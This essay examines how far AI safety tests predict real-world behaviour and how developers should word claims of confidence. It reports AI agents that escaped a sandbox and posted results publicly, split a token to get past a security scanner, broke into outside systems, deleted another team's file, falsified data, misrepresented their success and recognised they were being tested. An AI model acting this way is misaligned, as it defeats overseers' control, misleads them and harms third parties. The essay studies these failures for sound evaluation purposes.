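Replayed conversations also have the advantage of looking like real ones. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, and 5.38 per cent of those from real conversations. In its reasoning, it mostly cited obvious clues such as exam-style questions. The rate at which it labelled replayed conversations as tests was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations.

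An AI model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested while it works, and doing so might not change its behaviour. In two groups of safety tests, GPT-5.2 stated in its reasoning that it was being evaluated in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of runs, compared with 0.018 per cent of real conversations.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has also looked inside its networks for awareness of being tested. For Claude Mythos 5.2, its reviewers judged that this awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, up from 32 to 36 per cent in three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a critic writing as cheema (2026) objects that the company gives almost no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because a reader cannot correct a test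 result for a bias of unknown size and direction. A year earlier, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic explained that the model had recognised the scenarios and that the company did not trust them to represent real situations.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models behave in tests and in comparable real situations when they meet a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six did worse in the tests, although most people would expect a model to behave better when it thinks someone is watching. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Describing the test's purpose to it did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved its success rate in opposite directions.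 The gap between tests and real situations was largest in the models that most often misjudged the test's purpose.

A model that misreads an artificial situation may therefore behave badly in a test but well in use. This error is less dangerous than the opposite one, but the prediction is still wrong, and test results can be either too flattering or too harsh. The 3/n calculation requires the trials to come from the same population as the uses, and both kinds of gap between test and use break that condition.

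### When tests reached the real world

The boundary between test and use is also less clear than the formula requires. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude exploiting a flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or fee, and using link-shortening services to get round limits on a tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal, briefed the White House and notified each agency.

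These cases arose in ordinary work such as searching the web, analysing scientific data and filling in forms. In most of them, Claude could not finish the task as given and worked around the obstacle when it should have stopped. Anthropic turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations. It thought clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures, but noted that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day. If a developer clarifies the instructions, the test results will improve but the test will be less like actual use.

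The report describes incidents but gives no rate, so nobody can compare it with a forecast. An earlier account, from September, is more relevant to prediction. In cybersecurity exercises, Claude models were told they had no internet access, but they did have it, and they broke into outside systems. Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing had not warned of misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tested models on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added such tests, but it considers building tests that represent real use an open research problem. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* had already listed, as a limitation of its safety argument, that it might underestimate how often models recognise evaluations.

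### What a cheating rate predicts

Independent testers now publish results for many models at once. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

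The gap between the two rates is so wide that the models almost certainly differ in some important way. But the rates measure behaviour in test scenarios. They do not forecast how often a customer's agent will cheat, which also depends on how often customers' tasks offer the opportunity. If one task in 1,000 resembles the scenarios, ten million tasks a day would produce about 6,300 cases of cheating at the higher rate and 80 at the lower. If one in ten does, both numbers are a hundred times larger.

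An average can also hide where the cheating happens. A rate of 0.8 per cent over 25 scenarios could mean that the agent cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the others. A customer whose work resembles that scenario would see far more cheating than other customers. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which at least makes it harder for developers to train models on them.

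Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built. The 13 large changes at OpenAI are among the few published data on whether models that do better in tests are also safer in use. For almost half of those changes, results on the difficult prompts indicated the wrong direction of change or no direction.

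### Why there are so few comparisons

A proper comparison needs a failure rate forecast before anyone has seen the outcome, a measurement of real use after release, and the same definition of failure in both. The GPT-5.4 study meets these conditions, but it covers one company's chatbot over two weeks, and by November 2026 OpenAI had already moved on to GPT-6.2.

Other studies provide either a forecast or a measurement of behaviour in use, but not both. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions. It found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2 per cent of them, and of agents misrepresenting their success in about another 2 per cent. A test of a few hundred realistic sessions should have revealed behaviour this frequent, but the study does not compare its results with a forecast.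 Gray Swan's figures provide a forecast but no measurement of behaviour in use.

Relying on tests can reduce the evidence about whether they work. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) considers companies that used to try each change to a language-model product on some of their users before adopting it. When a company starts approving changes on test scores alone, it stops measuring their real effects. A customer-support agent's scores could keep improving while it solved no more customers' problems, and the remaining user trials might show nothing unusual. The paper proposes measuring the real effects of a random selection of the approved changes anyway, along with some of the rejected ones if necessary.

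A developer can monitor a random sample of what it releases, but it can hardly release a model that failed a test for dangerous behaviour to learn whether the test was right. Comparisons with real use will therefore come almost entirely from models that looked safe enough to release. They can reveal failures that the tests missed, but they will provide much less evidence of how often the tests flag a model as dangerous when it would have behaved well.

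## Which words state confidence in AI behaviour accurately

AI developers seldom know how well their tests predict a model's behaviour in use, but they still have to tell customers and regulators how far to trust the model. They face much the same choice of words as the hydrologists who wanted to replace "validated" with terms such as "model testing".

### How AI organisations word it now

The US standards institute, NIST, still uses "validation". *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, takes its definition from an international standard for quality management. The definition requires objective evidence that "the requirements for a specific intended use or application have been fulfilled". Like Rykiel's definition, it ties validation to a purpose, so the argument from logic hardly affects it. Its weakness is that a company can set requirements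 that are easy to meet. NIST leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgement.

The same definition describes validation as a kind of "confirmation", the word that Oreskes and colleagues recommended as a more modest replacement for "validation". They meant partial support, whereas the standard uses the word to mean establishing that something is so. NIST's definition of safety is also narrower than the everyday meaning, because it requires only that a system not endanger people, property or the environment "under defined conditions". A company that repeats only the word "safe" leaves out those conditions. NIST is revising the framework.

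OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra's alignment in two different ways when it released the model in September 2026. Its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, called the model the most intelligent and most aligned in the world, where "aligned" roughly means that a model does what its developers and users intend. *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI's summary dated the same day, claims only that Astra is "better aligned" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

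OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that replayed 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff with Astra and an earlier model, Sol. A monitoring system flagged serious misbehaviour, meaning actions a reasonable user would strongly object to, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. If the two models were equally prone to it, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. "Better aligned" is therefore a fair summary of this test, although Astra did worse in one category, searching for passwords and other credentials. The claim that Astra is the best-aligned model in the world has much less support, because the card's alignment tests compare it only with OpenAI's own earlier models.

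Six days after the release, OpenAI added to the card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Konikow and Bredehoeft make a similar argument about groundwater models. In one test, for example, Astra never attacked the computer services that OpenAI had planted as bait, while Sol attacked them in 55.4 per cent of runs. OpenAI says Astra's result is limited evidence about other tasks. But the summary includes the card's paragraph on alignment without its last sentence, which directs readers to the limitations, so people who read only the summary get the conclusion and only part of the reasoning.

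Wording can also change within a single document. At the start of the card, OpenAI writes that it has "not seen evidence" that Astra can hide its reasoning inside innocent-looking text. Later it writes that its evaluations indicate that Astra "is not able to" do so, which changes a report of what the testers saw into a claim about what the model can do. The critical review *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* includes this claim among several that "seem unjustified".

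In a 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. This is candid about the remaining risk, but one reader may take "very low" to mean one in a hundred and another one in a million. Google DeepMind tends to report whether a model has reached a set level of capability. In November 2025 it stated that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any of its "critical capability levels", at which it thinks a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. This tells a reader that the model is below those levels but not how close it is, although the company also uses a lower "alert threshold" as an early warning.

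The outside testers whose results appear in the Astra card were more explicit about what they had not shown. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, found falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. It found none in 20,000 other runs, in which the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. A company that had run only the second version could have used the 3/n rule to put the failure rate below 0.015 per cent, and this would have been correct for that prompt. The rate with the first prompt was about 11 times that limit. Apollo also found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41 to 51 per cent of samples, depending on how much reasoning the testers requested. It did not consider low rates of misbehaviour in its tests to be substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment.

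The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra on simulated hacking exercises. When the rules did not mention internet access, Astra took malicious action against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the rules more clearly prohibited internet access, it did so in 2 of 500. In a separate test, the institute found no instances of Astra sabotaging safety research, but warned that it had tested only a narrow range of undesired behaviours. "We found no instances" is good wording because it clearly describes the result of a search, but readers also need to know how many runs the search covered.

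### Safety cases

Developers and governments increasingly want these results arranged into a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear and aviation engineers have long used safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan write that the conclusion of a safety case is that a system is "acceptably safe" in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) equates "safe enough" with posing no unacceptable risk. Each of these phrases depends on a threshold that somebody has to set.

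A safety case is useful mainly because it sets out the steps of an argument so that critics can challenge them. In 2024 AISI's researchers and colleagues published a template for arguing that a model is too weak to help much with cyberattacks. The developer lists the ways an attack could happen, chooses test tasks to represent each one, and argues that a model that fails the tasks could not carry out the attacks. A critic can object to any step, for instance by naming an attack that none of the tasks represents. A developer can't use this argument for Astra, which OpenAI says has reached the highest level of cyber capability in its framework. For such a model the argument has to rest on safeguards and the model's own behaviour, which are both harder to establish.

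AISI's researchers have also sketched a safety case for a model trained through debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. The case depends on four claims: that the model has become good at the debate game, that doing well in the game implies it is mostly honest, that it will not become much less honest in use, and that the setting can tolerate some errors. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure of each claim. If the claims are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.9 to the power 4, or 66 per cent, which leaves about a one in three chance that at least one is false. If they aren't independent, the chance that all four hold could be anywhere from 60 per cent, if no two of them can be false together, to 90 per cent, if they can only be false together.

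In 2025, Stephen Barrett and colleagues noted that the top claim of a safety case is usually a yes-or-no statement, which developers often cannot make unequivocally in practice. They therefore asked how much confidence to attach to it. They found it difficult to put numbers on that confidence, but by trying, they saw where the argument needed work. Their experience suggests that the numbers are worth producing even if nobody should rely on them much.

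OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, called safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubted that it could yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Readers should therefore not give its early safety cases as much weight as those for nuclear power.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. If the evidence falls short of the standard, OpenAI may stop the training or withhold the model. OpenAI also says that, with today's methods, it cannot rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research. After public release, however, it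 treats alignment as its main protection against misbehaviour by the model itself. These positions are compatible because a model in research has not finished its safety training, but they make it important for "aligned" to have a definite meaning by the time of release.

### The candidate words

The table compares the words that modellers, regulators and AI developers have used or proposed, for a reader who sees only the word and not the accompanying document.

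| Wording | What a reader may infer | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | Somebody has proved that the system is safe | People can prove mathematical properties of a network, but not how it will behave in use |
| Validated | It passed, and is safe wherever people use it | NIST's definition covers one intended use, and the word on its own does not name it |
| Evaluated | Experts looked and found nothing serious | It is equally true of a model that did badly |
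| Tested | It passed the tests | It leaves out both the tests and the result |
| Confirmed | The matter is settled | Philosophers mean only partial support, the opposite of what most people hear |
| Corroborated | Independent evidence agrees | It gives no degree of support, and the evidence often comes from the developer |
| Adequate for a stated purpose | It is good enough for this job | Whoever sets the criterion can make it lenient |
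| Reasonable expectation | A careful authority is satisfied | It describes the authority's state of mind, at a level nobody has defined |
| A numerical probability | Somebody has measured the risk | The number usually assumes that use will resemble the tests |

"Tested" and "evaluated" report an activity. "Confirmed", "corroborated" and a probability describe the support for a claim. "Adequate" is a judgement about a use, and "reasonable expectation", which American regulators adopted for waste repositories after closure, is a standard for making a decision. "Validated" can have all of these meanings at once, which is convenient for an author, but a reader cannot tell whether a company ran some tests, got good results, or decided that the results were good enough.

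No word in the table is accurate by itself. "Tested" is accurate when followed by the result, and "adequate" when followed by the purpose and the criterion. "Verified" is accurate for a proof about a network's weights if the sentence says what the proof covers. "Confirmed" is harder to justify because philosophers use it in a sense that needs a footnote, which most readers won't see.

### The climate panel's two scales

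The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has tried to fix the meaning of such words. Hundreds of scientists write its reports, which would be hard to compare if each scientist used "likely" differently. Its 2010 guidance gives authors two scales.

One scale is for likelihood. "Virtually certain" means a probability of at least 99 per cent, "very likely" at least 90, "likely" at least 66, and "about as likely as not" between 33 and 66. "Unlikely" means at most 33 per cent, "very unlikely" at most 10, and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1.

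The other scale rates confidence from "very low" to "very high", without numbers. Authors choose a level based on how much good evidence exists and how far the evidence and the experts agree. Likelihood is how probable an outcome is, while confidence is how well supported the statement about it is. For example, the probability that a fair coin lands heads is only 50 per cent, but anyone who has tossed it a thousand times can state that figure with very high confidence. Authors normally give a likelihood only when their confidence is high, and otherwise report the confidence alone.

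The scales can also work together. In its 2021 report, the panel gave a "very likely" range of 2 to 5 °C for how much the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. It had high confidence in the lower end and only medium confidence in the upper one. A single confidence rating for the whole range would have hidden that the evidence against warming below 2 °C was stronger than the evidence against warming above 5 °C, which matters to a government planning for the worst.

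This separation suits AI tests, where the measured failure rate gives the likelihood and the test's resemblance to real use determines the confidence. Apollo's 20,000 clean runs supported, with fairly high confidence, a very low likelihood of falsified data under that prompt. Confidence that the likelihood was also very low for prompts in general should have been low, as the 17 failures under the other prompt show.

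The panel's likelihood terms need changing before anyone uses them for AI, because the lowest, "exceptionally unlikely", covers every probability up to 1 per cent. A failure described that way could still happen 100,000 times a day in a system that people use ten million times a day. Developers need either terms for probabilities as low as one in a million or the numbers themselves.

### What readers make of the terms

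David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por tested the likelihood terms on members of the public in 2009. They showed people sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability the authors had in mind. Readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50 per cent than the panel intended, reading "very likely" as less likely and "very unlikely" as more likely. Their answers also varied widely, partly with their views on climate change. Budescu and colleagues later found the same tendency in samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages.

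Both studies also tested printing the numbers beside the words, as in "very likely (greater than 90 per cent)". This brought readers closer to the intended meaning and helped them tell the terms apart. In the first study, it worked whatever the readers' politics. Adding the numbers takes little effort, and a key at the front of a long report is a poor substitute because few people will turn back to it.

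Experts do not fully separate the two scales either. In a survey of IPCC authors that Astrid Kause and colleagues published in 2022, respondents gave wider probability ranges for a likelihood term when the sentence said "medium confidence" than when it said "high confidence", although the panel's guidance gives each term one fixed range. This is natural, because a person who hears that the evidence is moderate will trust the number less. A writer who uses both scales should therefore explain in plain words why confidence is limited, for instance because nobody has tested the agent with hostile users.

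A fixed vocabulary also cannot make a vague claim precise. A committee of the world's science academies that reviewed the panel's procedures in 2010 criticized some authors for assigning high confidence to statements so vague that they were hard to refute. "The model is well aligned (high confidence)" would have the same fault.

### One claim, rewritten

Suppose that a company has built a coding agent for its programmers and worries that it will delete files it should leave alone. The company runs 3,000 trials and sees no such deletion. It could announce:

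> The model has been validated as safe.

This names no behaviour and no use, and the passive verb hides who did the validating. A programmer might reasonably take it to cover leaked passwords, which nobody tested. Taking the hydrologists' advice and choosing a neutral verb gives:

> The company tested whether the agent deletes files it should leave alone.

The sentence is true, and now names a behaviour, but it would be just as true if the agent had deleted something in every trial. Adding the result helps:

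> In 3,000 trials, the agent never deleted a file outside the folder it was working in.

A reader still cannot tell whether these were realistic tasks or 3,000 versions of one easy question. The next version describes the use and the conditions, and turns the result into a limit:

> In 3,000 tasks drawn at random from the programmers' September requests and replayed on copies of their files, the agent never deleted a file outside its folder. On tasks like these, the rate is probably below one in 1,000.

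"Probably" stands here for the 95 per cent confidence of the 3/n rule. The phrase "on tasks like these" does a lot of work, so the full version states what it leaves out, and which finding would withdraw the claim:

> Version 3 of the agent never deleted a file outside its folder in 3,000 tasks drawn at random from the programmers' September requests and replayed on copies of their files. From this, the company estimates with 95 per cent confidence that the rate on similar tasks is below one in 1,000. It has not tested the agent on live systems, alongside other agents or with users who try to trick it. It will withdraw this statement if it finds more than 15 deletions outside the folder in the first 10,000 real tasks.

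The figure of 15 comes from the limit. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the company should expect about ten deletions in 10,000 tasks, and would see 16 or more only about 5 per cent of the time. More than 15 would therefore be good evidence that the rate is above the limit, or that real tasks differ from the tests.

Many programmers will find this number alarming. The statement could still be true after fifteen deleted files, and if the programmers run 10,000 tasks a day, the company has ruled out only deletion rates above ten a day. The evidence for the first version was just as weak, but the longer sentence makes that clear, so the company can now decide whether to run 30,000 trials, keep backups, or make the agent ask before it deletes anything.

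Someone might prefer a single probability, such as the chance that the next 3,000 tasks will be clean too. Calculating it requires an assumption about how likely each failure rate was before the test. If every rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely, Bayes' rule gives (n + 1)/(2n + 1) after n clean trials, or almost exactly 50 per cent. Statisticians often use the Jeffreys prior instead, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1 and raises the answer to about 71 per cent. Both figures come from the same data, so readers cannot check a company's figure of 71 per cent unless it also states the assumption. Both figures also depend on October's tasks resembling September's.

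Developers seldom state in advance what would change their minds about a model, though they do sometimes withdraw one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a research model that could work alone for very long periods. The developers had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and posted the results on a public website. In another task it split an access token in two to get past a security scanner. OpenAI's tests before deployment had not caught such behaviour. The company suspended access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

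OpenAI rightly concluded that test conditions "will never perfectly match" those of actual use. It then reported no serious circumvention of safeguards in the "several weeks" since access resumed. This wording is honest but incomplete, because a reader needs the number of sessions to apply the 3/n rule.

### Whether careful wording works

One objection is that nobody will read the hedges. The flood forecast for Grand Forks came with disclaimers, and local officials took its figures as limits anyway. The Astra release suggests how hedges disappear, with each shorter document keeping the claim and dropping some of the conditions. A sentence as long as the full version will not survive a press release either. But the company could publish a short version that keeps the most important condition:

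> No wrongful deletions in 3,000 ordinary tasks; not tested against attackers.

In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, on how people respond when writers admit that a figure is uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only a little, and mostly when writers expressed the uncertainty in words rather than as a numerical range. A company that prints the range therefore probably loses less trust than it fears. These experiments used news items and official statistics, however, and a procurement officer comparing two chatbots may respond differently.

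Neutral words have the opposite problem, because they can hide a bad result. A vendor could truthfully write that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash "has been evaluated for cheating by an independent laboratory" and leave out that it cheated in 62.8 per cent of Gray Swan's runs. A vendor who writes "validated" at least commits to a good result, so a customer can complain if the result was bad. This is a drawback of the vocabulary that the hydrologists and the Environmental Protection Agency preferred. The best remedy is to treat "evaluated" and "tested" as incomplete without a number.

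A company can abuse "adequate" more subtly, by lowering the standard. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a highly capable model until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". A group of the company's own leaders recommends the safeguards, senior management approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework similarly required a company body to find the safety case adequate before general release. In both cases the company that wants to release the model also decides what is sufficient. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

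Stating a model's purpose does not stop anyone from later loosening the criterion for "adequate", but a criterion published before the test makes any loosening visible, as the pass marks at the Faultless site did. It also helps if someone other than the modellers sets the criterion. Whether the model is adequate is then still a judgement, but outsiders can see who made it.

The strongest practical objection is that someone has to decide yes or no. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reports that OpenAI wants the law to require "alignment-evaluation gates" before deployment. At such a gate, a regulator has to either allow deployment or block it, whatever their degree of confidence. Defenders of "validated" can fairly say that their word gives the regulator the yes-or-no answer the job requires.

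The official needs a word, but it can describe the decision, such as "approved" or "licensed". The official might write that the agency approves version 3 for the company's own programmers, on backed-up files, until March, and attach the long sentence as the reason. If the 16th deletion turns up, the agency can withdraw the approval without any argument over whether the model was ever valid. The public may still take "approved" to mean "safe", as it does with "validated". But an approval has an issuer, a scope and an end date, and people know from medicines and aircraft that an authority can withdraw it.
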